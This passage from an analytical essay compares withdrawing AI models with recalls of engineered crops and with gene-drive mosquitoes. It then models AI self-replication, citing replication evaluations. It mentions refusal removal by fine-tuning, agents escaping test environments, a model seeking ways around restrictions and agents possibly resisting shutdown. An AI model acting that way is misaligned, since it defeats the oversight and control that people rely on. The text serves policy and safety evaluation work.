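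Wu, who studied 61,846 posts, sympathizes with the protesters more than that researcher does. Wu argues that a newer model doesn't replace an old one unless it also does what people valued in the old one, and that companies should find out what that was before retiring a model. The two positions are compatible, because a developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly would do well to have a substitute that its users will accept.

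OpenAI also tried a partial withdrawal. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This kept GPT-4o out of the conversations that worried the company most and left it available for everything else. Users protested about this too. Only the developer of a hosted model can do this, because it requires seeing each conversation as it happens.

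A withdrawal goes too far if it prevents outside researchers from testing the model later. This happened with the later version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew best. OpenAI never issued a fixed, dated copy of that version, and removed it from the API four days after retiring it from ChatGPT. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so it could at least bring a retired model back.

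Some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it disappeared, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Others asked OpenAI to publish the weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group argued that publishing them was reasonable because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover emotional manipulation, which the lawsuits allege. Publishing the weights would also end OpenAI's power to withdraw the model. Crop companies have already had to withdraw products that were in other people's hands.

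### StarLink maize

StarLink was a Bt maize whose insect-killing protein, Cry9C, broke down slowly in fluids that imitate human digestion, as some food allergens do. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore let farmers grow StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses such as biofuel, and required its maker, later part of Aventis, to keep it out of people's food. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) describes what happened next.

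Farmers planted about 350,000 acres of StarLink in 2000, less than half a percent of US maize. That September, a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Aventis stopped selling the seed on September 26 and on October 12 asked EPA to cancel its approval, after which nobody could legally sell it for planting. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, according to CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agricultural college. Aventis and the US Department of Agriculture also ran a program to buy StarLink grain and send it to permitted uses.

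The grain already in circulation was hard to take back because dealers mix maize from many farms. Government scientists approved two test kits that could detect about one StarLink kernel in 800. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then advised the mills that make corn flour and meal to test every shipment of yellow maize and send any that failed to animal feed or industrial use. Over the following years, mills and grain handlers ran more than 4 million tests on more than 4 billion bushels.

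This worked. In 2001 EPA expected the protein to be essentially gone from grain within two to three years and from food within four to five. Its scientific advisers agreed, but warned that traces of DNA might last much longer. The last confirmed positive test at a US mill came in 2003, and in 2006 EPA counted 99.99% of more than 412 million bushels as free of the protein. The agency's estimate of how much of the protein a heavily exposed person might eat fell about 8,000-fold, from 57 micrograms a day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. EPA's advisers thought the first figure was too high, but the fall was still more than a thousandfold if we start from Aventis's estimate, which was about a seventh as large.

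Nobody could prove that the level had reached zero. The protein also occurs naturally in soil, which complicates test results. Government scientists tested maize seed from the 1970s and 1980s to see whether it would give false positives. In 2008 EPA concluded that continued testing no longer protected anyone, and FDA (2008) withdrew its advice to the mills.

Investigators never linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. The costs were mostly commercial. Exports to Asia fell, and in 2003 Aventis and a seed company agreed to pay farmers $110 million to settle a lawsuit over lost sales.

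Maize is unusually easy to recall. Most American farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, the plant has no wild relatives near their fields, and it rarely survives for long without a farmer. Once nobody was planting StarLink, most of the remaining work was to use up the old harvests and keep them out of human food. Officials also had only a small number of mills at which to catch StarLink.

### LibertyLink rice

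StarLink was at least an approved crop, so people knew what to look for. LibertyLink rice 601, a herbicide-tolerant variety, was never meant to leave its test plots. Field trials ran from 1998 to 2001, and the developer didn't apply to sell it. In the summer of 2006 Bayer, which had taken over the line, told the government that traces of it had turned up in commercial long-grain rice. Investigators never worked out how the gene had reached the seed supply.

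American officials saw no danger to health or the environment and ordered no food recall. But several other countries refused American rice, which threatened an export market worth $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), an audit for Congress. The industry could get rid of the gene only by discarding the seed that carried it, so farmers gave up Cheniere, a popular variety. The European Union required tests on American long-grain rice until 2010. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay US growers up to $750 million.

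In November 2006, after the contamination had been found, the US Department of Agriculture also deregulated the rice, so traces of it were no longer illegal in the United States. That is sensible if the traces are harmless, but it ended the recall before all the rice had been removed.

GAO counted six cases between 2000 and 2008 in which engineered crops got into food, animal feed or crops grown for either without authorization. It found no evidence that any of these releases had harmed people or animals. Crop developers had reported most of the known violations themselves, and nobody knew how many others there had been. In response to these incidents, EPA stopped approving engineered crops for animal feed only.

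The two recalls suggest that the size of a release matters less than how early someone notices it and how strict the buyers are. The rice escaped from small trials and was harmless as far as anyone knows, but it cost its owner several times as much as the StarLink farmers' settlement because foreign customers would not accept it.

### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

Unlike rice and maize, which mostly depend on farmers, creeping bentgrass can survive without cultivation. The lawn-care company Scotts and Monsanto engineered this golf-course grass to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate. It lives for years, spreads by runners and tiny seeds, sheds pollen into the wind and can cross with wild relatives. In 2003 farmers in central Oregon were growing about 400 acres of it under a trial permit, inside a control district meant to keep it away from the state's grass-seed industry.

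That year Watrud and colleagues, a team of mostly EPA scientists, collected seed from other bentgrass in the area and tested the seedlings. They reported in 2004 that most of the gene flow was within 2 kilometers, but they also found the engineered gene in the offspring of wild plants 14 kilometers away and of potted plants they had set out 21 kilometers away to detect pollen. Because the seedlings grew in a greenhouse, the results showed how far pollen could travel, but not that the grass had established itself at those distances.

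Later surveys showed that the bentgrass had established itself closer to the fields. Scotts took the trial fields out of production and tried to kill the escaped plants but missed many of them. When Zapiola and colleagues tested 585 bentgrass plants in and around the district in 2006, 62% carried the gene. Scotts agreed to a $500,000 penalty in 2007. In 2010, people found the grass in eastern Oregon, where it had probably spread from other trial fields across the border in Idaho.

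The grass grows well along irrigation canals. It was engineered to resist glyphosate, one of the few weedkillers that people may spray near water, so the most convenient way of removing it doesn't work. The harm is mainly economic, because somebody has to keep the canals clear and seed growers worry about losing customers abroad.

In January 2017 the Department of Agriculture deregulated the bentgrass, although it was still growing wild in Oregon and Idaho and nobody had managed to remove it. By contrast, the traces of rice that officials had legalized were already disappearing. Scotts had promised not to sell the grass and to help control it for a limited time, but growing or moving it no longer requires a federal permit.

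### Why nobody can recall open weights

Developers have even less control over weights they have published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that no one can roll back every copy of a model once the public can download it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People can store the file at home, run it on a rented computer or post it somewhere else under another name.

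OpenAI (2024) gave US officials an example of the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Working with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted hackers linked to several governments who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assist their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. They may still have switched to another developer's models, which OpenAI could not prevent.

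The developer of an open-weight model has two main tools, and both work best on people who mean no harm. A license can forbid certain uses, as Meta's Llama licenses do, but it is useful only against someone the developer can identify and sue. A takedown removes the model from the large sites where most people look for one. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

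Users can also train a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this. Developers are trying to make this harder, and one promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In one study, this was ten times as effective against later tampering as defenses added after training, although it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

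Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become. It reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is the right kind of test for a release that nobody can reverse, because it shows some of what other people could do with the model. It still can't cover methods invented later, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no reliable way to measure how well such safeguards would hold up against real attackers.

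### What keeps a gene or a file in existence

An escaped gene lasts if it helps the plants that carry it reproduce, or at least does little to hinder them. If a rare gene makes its carriers 10% less successful at reproducing, its share of the population falls by about 10% each generation, to about 12% of its starting level after 20 generations (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A gene that doesn't hinder reproduction doesn't decline this way, although it may still die out by chance. Glyphosate tolerance seems to do little to hinder bentgrass.

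A model file needs no such advantage. It lasts as long as one person keeps it, and keeping it costs almost nothing. This makes a partial recall much less useful. If a food recall removes 99% of the contaminated grain, people eat about 99% less of it. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, a hundred copies remain, and any one of their owners can post it again. (Models that copy themselves would make this worse.)

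Model files are easier to control than seeds in one way, because a model does nothing until someone runs it, and the largest need more computing power than most people own. If the companies that rent out computers refused to run a recalled model of that size, many users would have to give it up, though people could still run models small enough for a laptop. The companies would first have to recognize the recalled model. They could easily identify an exact copy from its digital fingerprint, but even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint, and there is no equivalent of the StarLink test kit for altered copies.

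Someone with a model's weights can also deliberately change what it does by training it for a task its developer never considered, then share the result. A copy that causes trouble two years later may therefore be one that nobody tested before the release. I know of no crop recall with a similar problem. A breeder can cross an engineered plant with another variety, but the inserted gene keeps making the same protein. StarLink's gene would have made only Cry9C, so officials knew what they were looking for and what it might do.

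### The case for releasing weights anyway

Defenders of open weights argue that releasing them does little harm, and that it prevents more harm than it causes. If either is true, it matters less that a release is permanent.

Outside researchers who study released weights may find flaws that the developer missed or would prefer not to discuss. People can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that more scrutiny doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the flaws. A fix also helps less than it would with a hosted model, because it reaches only the people who install it. Attackers can study the weights too, and sometimes learn how to defeat similar closed models.

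Capable models help both defenders and attackers of computer networks. OpenAI suggested that the developer of a dangerous model could give early access to companies that run critical infrastructure, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. It also argued that today's most advanced AI abilities will eventually spread widely whatever any one developer does, so society has to prepare for them, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good argument for preparing but a weaker one for publishing weights now, because preparation takes time and an early release leaves less of it.

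Another defense is that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. Bengio and colleagues call this the marginal risk. It is a fair standard for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to get. But small additions build up. If each new release raises the yearly risk of some harm by 5%, people might not object to any one of them, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. Each developer can also use the others' releases as its baseline, and those releases can't be taken back either.

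Old models also lose much of their importance. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a criminal has little reason to use weights from 2023. How much this reduces the risk depends on the harm. A hacker has to beat defenders who use newer models, so an old model becomes less useful for hacking as those defenders improve. But a model that could teach someone to make a dangerous pathogen could still do so ten years later, and newer models would reduce that danger only if they helped people detect or treat the disease.

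Models with released weights can also become more capable after release. A growing share of progress comes from techniques that developers apply after the main training, and users can apply some of these to a model they downloaded long ago. Tests done on the day of release can therefore underestimate what the model will later be able to do.

These replies make a good case for publishing most models, because most cannot do anything disastrous. They are much less convincing for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, because no equally capable model is available yet, defenders have had no time to prepare, and the developer cannot recall the weights if its tests were wrong.

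### What a legal order can do

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses, with a maximum of 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a hosted model, this could work within days, as OpenAI's rollback shows. For open weights, the provider could close its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it could do little about copies already made. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system covers returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Returning a file achieves nothing if the sender can keep a copy, and the provider cannot turn off a model on somebody else's computer. It may not even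 be able to cancel users' permission to use the model. GPT-4o's supporters asked OpenAI to use Apache 2.0, a common license that is irrevocable by its own terms.

If a model were ordered withdrawn, European companies that had built products on it would still probably drop it, and the large hosting sites would probably cooperate, but criminals would keep using it. A legal withdrawal could therefore remove many of the benefits of an open-weight model while leaving much of the harm. Legal action could reduce more of the harm from StarLink, because the protein reached people mainly through lawful mills that had strong reasons to keep it out.

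Altered copies raise a further problem, because requests under the Act go to a model's provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications take far less, so many altered copies would have no new provider to whom the Commission could send a request.

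The Commission's power is most useful before a model's weights are public. If a developer hosts the model for several months first, officials can examine it, and restrict it if necessary, while one company still controls every copy. Publishing the weights on the first day removes that period, and the developer will be unable to carry out a later order to restrict the model.

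## Self-replication: organisms that breed and models that are copied

A recall reduces the number of copies in other people's hands, but if the copies can reproduce, that number can rise again without another release. Reproduction also weakens the case for starting small. In Gans's model, the planner chooses how many people receive a system, and in a field trial, the company chooses how many hectares to plant. But if an organism breeds well in the wild, its maker chooses only the size of the first release, and later numbers depend on the organism and its environment.

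### A threshold at one

Biologists use the reproduction number, R, to describe how a population grows or shrinks. R is the average number of successors each individual leaves in the next generation, so a release of N individuals becomes about N × R^n after n generations. After 20 generations, the population is 12% of its starting size if R is 0.9 and 6.7 times its starting size if R is 1.1. But after one generation, 100 individuals have become either 90 or 110, and researchers running a short trial could easily mistake one case for the other.

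When R is below one, the maker still controls the total number of individuals. A release of N leads to N/(1 − R) across all generations, so releasing 100 with an R of 0.9 produces 1,000, including the first 100. Halving the release halves the total. When R is above one, the size of the release no longer determines the total, and the population grows until it runs short of something it needs.

Suppose officials then remove 99% of the population. If R is below one, the rest die out without further work. If R is 1.1, the population returns to its old size in about 48 generations, so the removal has only delayed the problem.

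Chance can end a small population even when R is above one. If the number of successors each individual leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, a single escaped individual has only about an 18% chance of founding a lasting population, but a group of ten has about an 86% chance. A few escapes that founded no lasting population are therefore weak evidence that R is below one.

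### From maize to mosquitoes

Maize is near the bottom of the scale. It depends on farmers, so people decide how much of it grows. Most crops are similar, because breeders have selected them for traits that farmers want, and those traits are often handicaps in the wild.

It is harder to tell whether R is above one for feral oilseed rape, which grows wild from spilled seed. Hundreds of engineered populations grow beside Japanese roads and ports, but trucks may be replenishing them by spilling more seed. If R is 0.9 and spills add 100 plants each generation, the population settles at 1,000 for as long as the spills continue. Someone counting the plants might think the population was sustaining itself. To find out, they would have to stop the spills and see whether the plants disappeared.

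R also depends on the surroundings. Herbicide tolerance raises it only where people spray the herbicide. R for the creeping bentgrass in Oregon seems to be above one along irrigation canals, where the grass keeps growing although nobody sows it.

Engineers can give a modified mosquito almost any R. Sterile males have an R of zero. Fertile mosquitoes with an added gene that makes them slightly worse at reproducing have an R below one, so the gene dwindles. A gene drive can raise the same gene's R above one, so that it spreads.

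### How a gene drive spreads

A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. The most studied drives use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the matching spot on the partner chromosome. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so the parent ends up with two copies to pass on.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for such a drive to spread from low numbers:

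f(1 + P) > 1

Here P is the chance that the cell copies the drive when it repairs the cut, and f is how well carriers reproduce compared with wild individuals. The left-hand side is the drive's R. In a stable population, each individual has two offspring on average and passes an ordinary gene to one of them. It passes a drive to 1 + P of them on average, and multiplying by f accounts for any harm the drive does to its carriers. This R measures the growth in copies of the gene, not in the number of insects, so a drive can spread through a mosquito population that isn't growing.

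With a drive that makes its carriers 10% worse at reproducing, the formula gives:

| Chance of copying, P | R | Copies after 10 generations for each one released, while the drive is rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary gene) | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 214 |

Most CRISPR drives reported by 2018 had a P between 0.37 and 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could spread while making its carriers up to 27% worse at reproducing, which is why malaria researchers want to use drives. Birungi Krystal, an entomologist at the Uganda Virus Research Institute, explains in Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* that her team wants mosquitoes to lay perhaps ten eggs at a time instead of up to 300. Under ordinary inheritance, a gene with this effect would soon disappear unless people kept releasing huge numbers of mosquitoes that carried it.

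### How few carriers are enough

The repair sometimes leaves a small mutation at the cut that stops the drive from recognizing the site. These resistant copies of the site build up and eventually displace a drive that harms its carriers. Noble and colleagues used simulations to test the suggestion, made in some earlier articles, that resistance would therefore stop an escaped drive from invading a wild population.

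They started with a population of 500, including 15 individuals with two copies of the drive, and assumed that the drive would reduce reproductive success by 10%. At each step, two parents mated, one offspring joined the population and one individual died. They ran the simulation thousands of times, with P set at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9. Resistance stopped the drive from taking over completely, but in all three cases, most of the population on average ended up permanently altered by either the drive or a resistant mutation that the drive had caused. With P at 0.5, the drive peaked at about 35% of the gene pool.

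The team then varied the size of the release. Very small releases often died out by chance, but releasing ten individuals made invasion nearly certain. Mosquito releases need to be somewhat larger because many offspring of a single mating survive to adulthood, which increases the role of chance. The team estimated that one individual in the model is equivalent to about seven malaria mosquitoes, so a release of ten would correspond to roughly 70 mosquitoes.

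In another simulation, the team divided the 500 individuals into five groups of 100 and released the drive in one of them. When one individual moved between groups every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to invade at least one other group. The drive stayed in the first group only if migration was much rarer.

These results come from simulations, which leave out things that might help containment, such as wild insects not mating with laboratory ones. The simulations also cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population might wipe out its carriers before any of them migrated. Still, the result held up when the team added several complications. For instance, more than half of the gene pool had to be resistant already to keep the drive's average peak below 10%.

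### Phased testing

Two years earlier, a committee of the US National Academies had proposed testing drives in steps. The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) sets out five phases:

- Phase 0 is planning. Researchers define in advance what would count as success, such as a 60% fall in the target population, and how they will confine the organism.
- Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and cages. Researchers check whether the drive behaves predictably over several generations, and develop ways to stop it.
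- Phase 2 is a small field test where the organism can't easily spread or survive, such as on an island.
- Phase 3 is a series of larger releases in the open.
- Phase 4 is long-term monitoring.

The committee wanted monitoring in place before the first release, because a gene drive could spread too fast for anyone to set up monitoring afterwards. It also suggested keeping a stock of unmodified organisms, so that people could restore the original population.

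This resembles the European rule for crops, but it is harder to follow. If a few dozen escaped mosquitoes are enough to start an invasion, a phase 2 trial that goes wrong may become a phase 3 trial without anyone's approval. Noble and colleagues warned that a gene drive could cross borders even from an island that seemed isolated.

A working group on malaria in Africa accepted much of this. Its paper, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018), replaced the separate field phases with a "continuum of expanding releases" and moved the main decision to the end of laboratory testing. Predators and parasites introduced to control a pest also spread and are hard to remove, and the main decision about them comes at the same point.

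That seems right for a gene drive, but it defeats much of the purpose of a staged release, because the field trial may reveal what laboratory tests missed only when the drive is already spreading. Makers therefore have to learn more before releasing something that reproduces more easily.

Scientists have also proposed reversal drives, which would spread through the altered population and overwrite the first drive. By 2016 these had worked only in the laboratory. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that a reversal drive would leave the CRISPR machinery in the population. It would also be a second self-spreading release, and people would want to test it before relying on it.

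### Designs that limit themselves

A safer approach is to build a drive that runs out or stays local. The main designs do this in different ways:

- A split drive keeps its parts in separate places in the genome. The part that spreads depends on another part that parents pass on in the ordinary way. As that part becomes rare, the drive stops.
- A daisy-chain drive extends this to several links. Each link drives the next, but nothing drives the first, so the chain loses its links one by one.
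- A threshold drive spreads only where it is already common. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, modeled several that work by pairing a poison with its antidote.

In effect, a threshold drive has an R that depends on how common the drive is. Suppose the threshold is 30%. If researchers release enough insects to make up 40% of a local population, the drive takes hold. If a few migrants then carry the drive into a neighboring population and it reaches only 5% there, it dies out. Researchers have to release many more insects, but they regain some control over where the drive spreads.

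This matters most where people want to remove a species from one place and keep it in another. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, so a gene drive could destroy the native population there if someone carried it across the Tasman Sea.

Malaria is the hardest case for these designs because the aim is to reach mosquitoes across a continent. James and colleagues knew of no modeling that showed a self-limiting version would appreciably reduce malaria across sub-Saharan Africa. They thought such a version could still help train staff and reassure regulators, but warned that it would take time and money and wouldn't behave exactly like a self-sustaining one. People would also keep dying of malaria during the delay. The World Health Organization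 estimates that the disease killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*.

Another compromise is to test the useful trait before adding the drive. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes two compatible strains of mosquito, one that blocks the malaria parasite and one with the drive. The team plans to test the first strain alone. The blocking trait can't spread far without the drive, so any harmful side effect would also be contained.

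### Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a nonprofit research consortium led by Imperial College London, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 and scaled up slowly. In 2019 it released sterile males there, the first engineered mosquitoes released in Africa. The field team wanted to learn how long the males survived, how far they flew and whether they joined mating swarms, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The release was not expected to reduce malaria.

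The next step was a fertile mosquito, without a gene drive, whose offspring are almost all male. Only female mosquitoes bite. The project released 16,000 of these mosquitoes on August 11, 2025, after two national agencies, an ethics committee and the villages concerned had approved. A week later the authorities ordered it to suspend work, and on August 22 the government ended the project throughout the country. Officials sprayed the release area with insecticide. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that they also sealed the laboratories and said they would destroy the remaining samples.

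Whether or not the decision was right, the government could still make it. The spraying may have missed some mosquitoes, but without a gene drive their added gene should become rarer and eventually disappear. In Noble and colleagues' model, releasing roughly 70 mosquitoes with a drive was enough for it to spread. A drive release of the same size would have involved more than 200 times as many, and an order a week later might have come too late.

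Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). The consortium is still working in Uganda with strains that lack a drive, but as of August 2026 it had no releases planned there. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California. In October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced a three-year study of engineered mosquitoes against an invasive malaria mosquito.

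So the evidence for the top of the scale comes from simulations and cage experiments. In the experiments, modest releases have quickly devastated captive populations. No one knows what R would be outdoors, and it would be hard to measure without taking the risk being assessed.

### AI models on the same scale

AI models are near the maize end today because people make the copies. A model with open weights spreads when people download it and pass it on, much as maize spreads when farmers sow it. Both can become very common without being able to reproduce by themselves.

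For an AI agent, R should count running copies, because a stored file is as inactive as a dormant seed. An agent's R is then the average number of independent working copies that each copy sets up before it stops, without a person deciding to help. If an agent starts a thousand helpers on its developer's computers, they are not independent, because the developer can still switch them all off together.

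R for an agent is the rate at which it sets up new copies multiplied by how long it runs. Suppose an agent sets up one working copy every two months. R is 1.5 if the average copy runs for three months before someone shuts it down, and 0.5 if it runs for one month. Defenders could therefore bring R below one by finding copies sooner, even if the agents copied themselves just as quickly.

Money limits R too. A copy that earns $900 a month but rents computers for $1,000 a month will eventually shut down, however skilled it is, unless someone else pays. Breaking even isn't enough either, because the copy also has to pay for its successors.

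### What replication tests have measured

RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, splits replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The five leading models the institute tested succeeded at many of the separate tasks, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none was a credible threat, though the abilities were improving quickly.

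Later that year, *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) graded models separately on replication and persistence. To count as self-replication, a copy had to run, last and work in different computing environments. The paper found significant obstacles, including models losing track of what they were doing and making poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

Both studies suggest that copying files is the easy part. A few lines of code can copy a file, and computer worms copied themselves between machines decades before chatbots existed. A large model also needs powerful hardware, someone or something to pay for it, and the ability to recover from failures.

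Some of the obstacles have probably shrunk since the 2025 results. Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in long tasks as a weakness in February 2026, but by that summer OpenAI had a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The break-ins from test environments in 2026 showed that agents could get into other people's computers. That is only one part of replication, and running a large model on such a computer for weeks without the owner noticing is harder. Identity checks are a different kind of obstacle, because their effectiveness depends partly on banks and cloud companies.

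Multiplying scores from separate tasks would not give R either. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps, multiplying gives about a 41% chance of completing all four. But a real agent might try repeatedly, which would raise its chances, or attract attention by failing, which would lower them. Tests that supply an account and a budget also leave out the need to obtain them, and that need would limit the agent's growth.

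### What favors control, and what doesn't

A mosquito can find water and blood almost anywhere in its range, but a large AI model needs expensive chips, whose owner pays for the electricity and can switch them off. The chips don't breed, so the number of copies can't exceed what the available chips can run. This dependence on hardware is the best reason to expect R to be low for the largest models, though it applies less to small ones.

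Other differences make an agent harder to control. A drive creates resistance to itself as it spreads, and a daisy chain loses its links. A model's ten-thousandth copy can be identical to the first. (This has one advantage, in that a defense that works against one exact copy works against them all.)

Borders also offer less protection against AI models than against modified organisms. Mosquitoes need wind, vehicles or a chain of neighboring populations to reach another country. A model file can cross the world in minutes or hours, so an AI developer can't use an island as a test site. The nearest equivalent is a computer with no outside connections.

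An agent may also act on purpose. Mosquitoes can become resistant to a spray over generations, as insects that happen to carry a helpful mutation survive and breed. An agent could instead notice someone trying to shut it down and respond the same day. It wouldn't have to value its own survival to do this, since it might just be trying to finish a task it was given. OpenAI's long-running model already looked for ways around restrictions for that kind of reason.

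People might also help a model replicate. Thousands of users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and some tried to rebuild it. If enough people were willing to pay for a model's computers, the number of copies could grow even if the model had no skill at replicating itself. Like the oilseed rape beside a busy road, the population of copies would look self-sustaining until the outside supply stopped.

To copy itself, an agent that runs on a hosted model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's computers. Open weights remove this obstacle because the agent can simply download them. A developer who runs the agent can still borrow the idea of a split drive by putting the agent's money, its access to rented computers and its access to its own weights under separate control, but this doesn't work once other people run the agent.

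### What would show that R is above one

Evaluators would need to see copies set up further copies without human help, over at least two or three generations. One successful copy would not be enough, just as one seedling beside a road doesn't make a plant invasive. Evaluators would also have to count the copies that failed.

They would also need a fair number of agents. Suppose 20 agents run until they are out of money or someone stops them, and together leave 30 independent successors. The estimate of R is 1.5, but if the number of successors varies at random, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.1. If the agents left 22 successors, the estimate would be 1.1, and the result would be consistent with either growth or decline.

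Outside a laboratory, the clearest sign of self-replication would be that the number of running copies kept rising after the developer and users had stopped supporting them, and while cloud companies were trying to remove them. By then it would be too late to use this evidence to decide whether to release the agent.

Evaluators therefore face the same problem as the designers of gene-drive trials. A sealed test is safe, but they have to guess how real banks, cloud companies and security teams would respond. They can partly avoid this guesswork by making the test easier than the real world, with cheap computers, simple ways to earn money and nobody trying to stop the agent. If the agent tries its best and R still stays well below one, it would probably do no better outside. If R rises above one, the agent still might not spread in the real world, but its developer would have good reason to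 keep the weights private until someone found out.

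## How fast a release spreads compared with how fast harm shows

So far, AI models have depended on people to copy them, but people can do that very quickly. A developer that releases a model in steps needs to see the harm from one step before taking the next. Whether this is possible depends on how fast use grows and how long the harm takes to show.

### Doubling time and delay

If a product's number of users doubles every D months and its harm takes L months to become known, that number will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D) by then.

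Suppose a model is released to 10,000 people and a harm goes unnoticed for six months. If use doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, to about 14,000 people before anyone knows. If use doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2^6, or 64, to 640,000 people.

Some damage builds up with use, so total use is a better measure of it than the number of users at the end of the delay. For each initial user, total use during the delay is (D/ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1) user-months. This is about 7 in the slow case and 91 in the fast one, compared with 6 if nobody else had joined.

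The delay has three parts: the harm has to develop, someone has to recognize it, and someone with authority has to act. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about the last part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello.

The formula treats L as fixed, which is reasonable for harm that takes time to develop but not for rare accidents. Suppose a model causes one serious accident per million user-months, and its developer spots the pattern after ten accidents. About ten people are harmed before then whether use grows quickly or slowly, and faster growth makes the discovery come sooner, though it also adds victims while the developer decides what to do. Rapid spread is therefore most dangerous when harm takes time to develop, because having many users does little to reveal such harm early.

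Exponential growth also has to end. Soybean engineered to tolerate herbicides went from 17% of US soybean land in 1997 to 68% in 2001, doubling twice in four years. A third doubling would have required 136% of the land. Growth slowed, and the share was 94% in 2014 and 96% in 2025. Once a release is this widespread, the formula no longer applies, because nearly everyone who could be exposed already is.

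### Soybeans and ChatGPT

The crop figures in this table come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. The ChatGPT figures are the weekly totals OpenAI announced.

| What grew | Start | End | Average doubling time | Growth during a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybean, share of US soybean land | 17% (1997) | 68% (2001) | 24 months | 1.2 times |
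| Bt maize, share of US maize land | 8% (1997) | 19% (2000) | 29 months | 1.2 times |
| Bt cotton, share of US cotton land | 15% (1997) | 37% (2001) | 37 months | 1.1 times |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 100 million (November 2023) | 800 million (October 2025) | 8 months | 1.7 times |

*Inheritance Patterns, Dominance and Cross-Resistance of Cry1Ab- and Cry1Ac-Selected Ostrinia furnacalis (Guenée)* calls engineered crops the most rapidly adopted crop technology in modern agriculture and reports that the area planted with them worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 175 million in 2013. On average, the area doubled about every two and a half years.

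ChatGPT grew much faster at first than it did later. Altman announced a million users five days after its launch, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that use was doubling about every nine days. The monthly doubling in the example above is therefore not extreme for software. But growth that fast can't last long, because three more doublings from October 2025 would give ChatGPT 6.4 billion weekly users, most of humanity.

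A new model can spread even faster than these figures suggest, because the developer of a popular product can switch its existing users to the new model. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to the flattering version of GPT-4o in two days, while a seed company with 90% of the market still has to wait for farmers to buy new seed.

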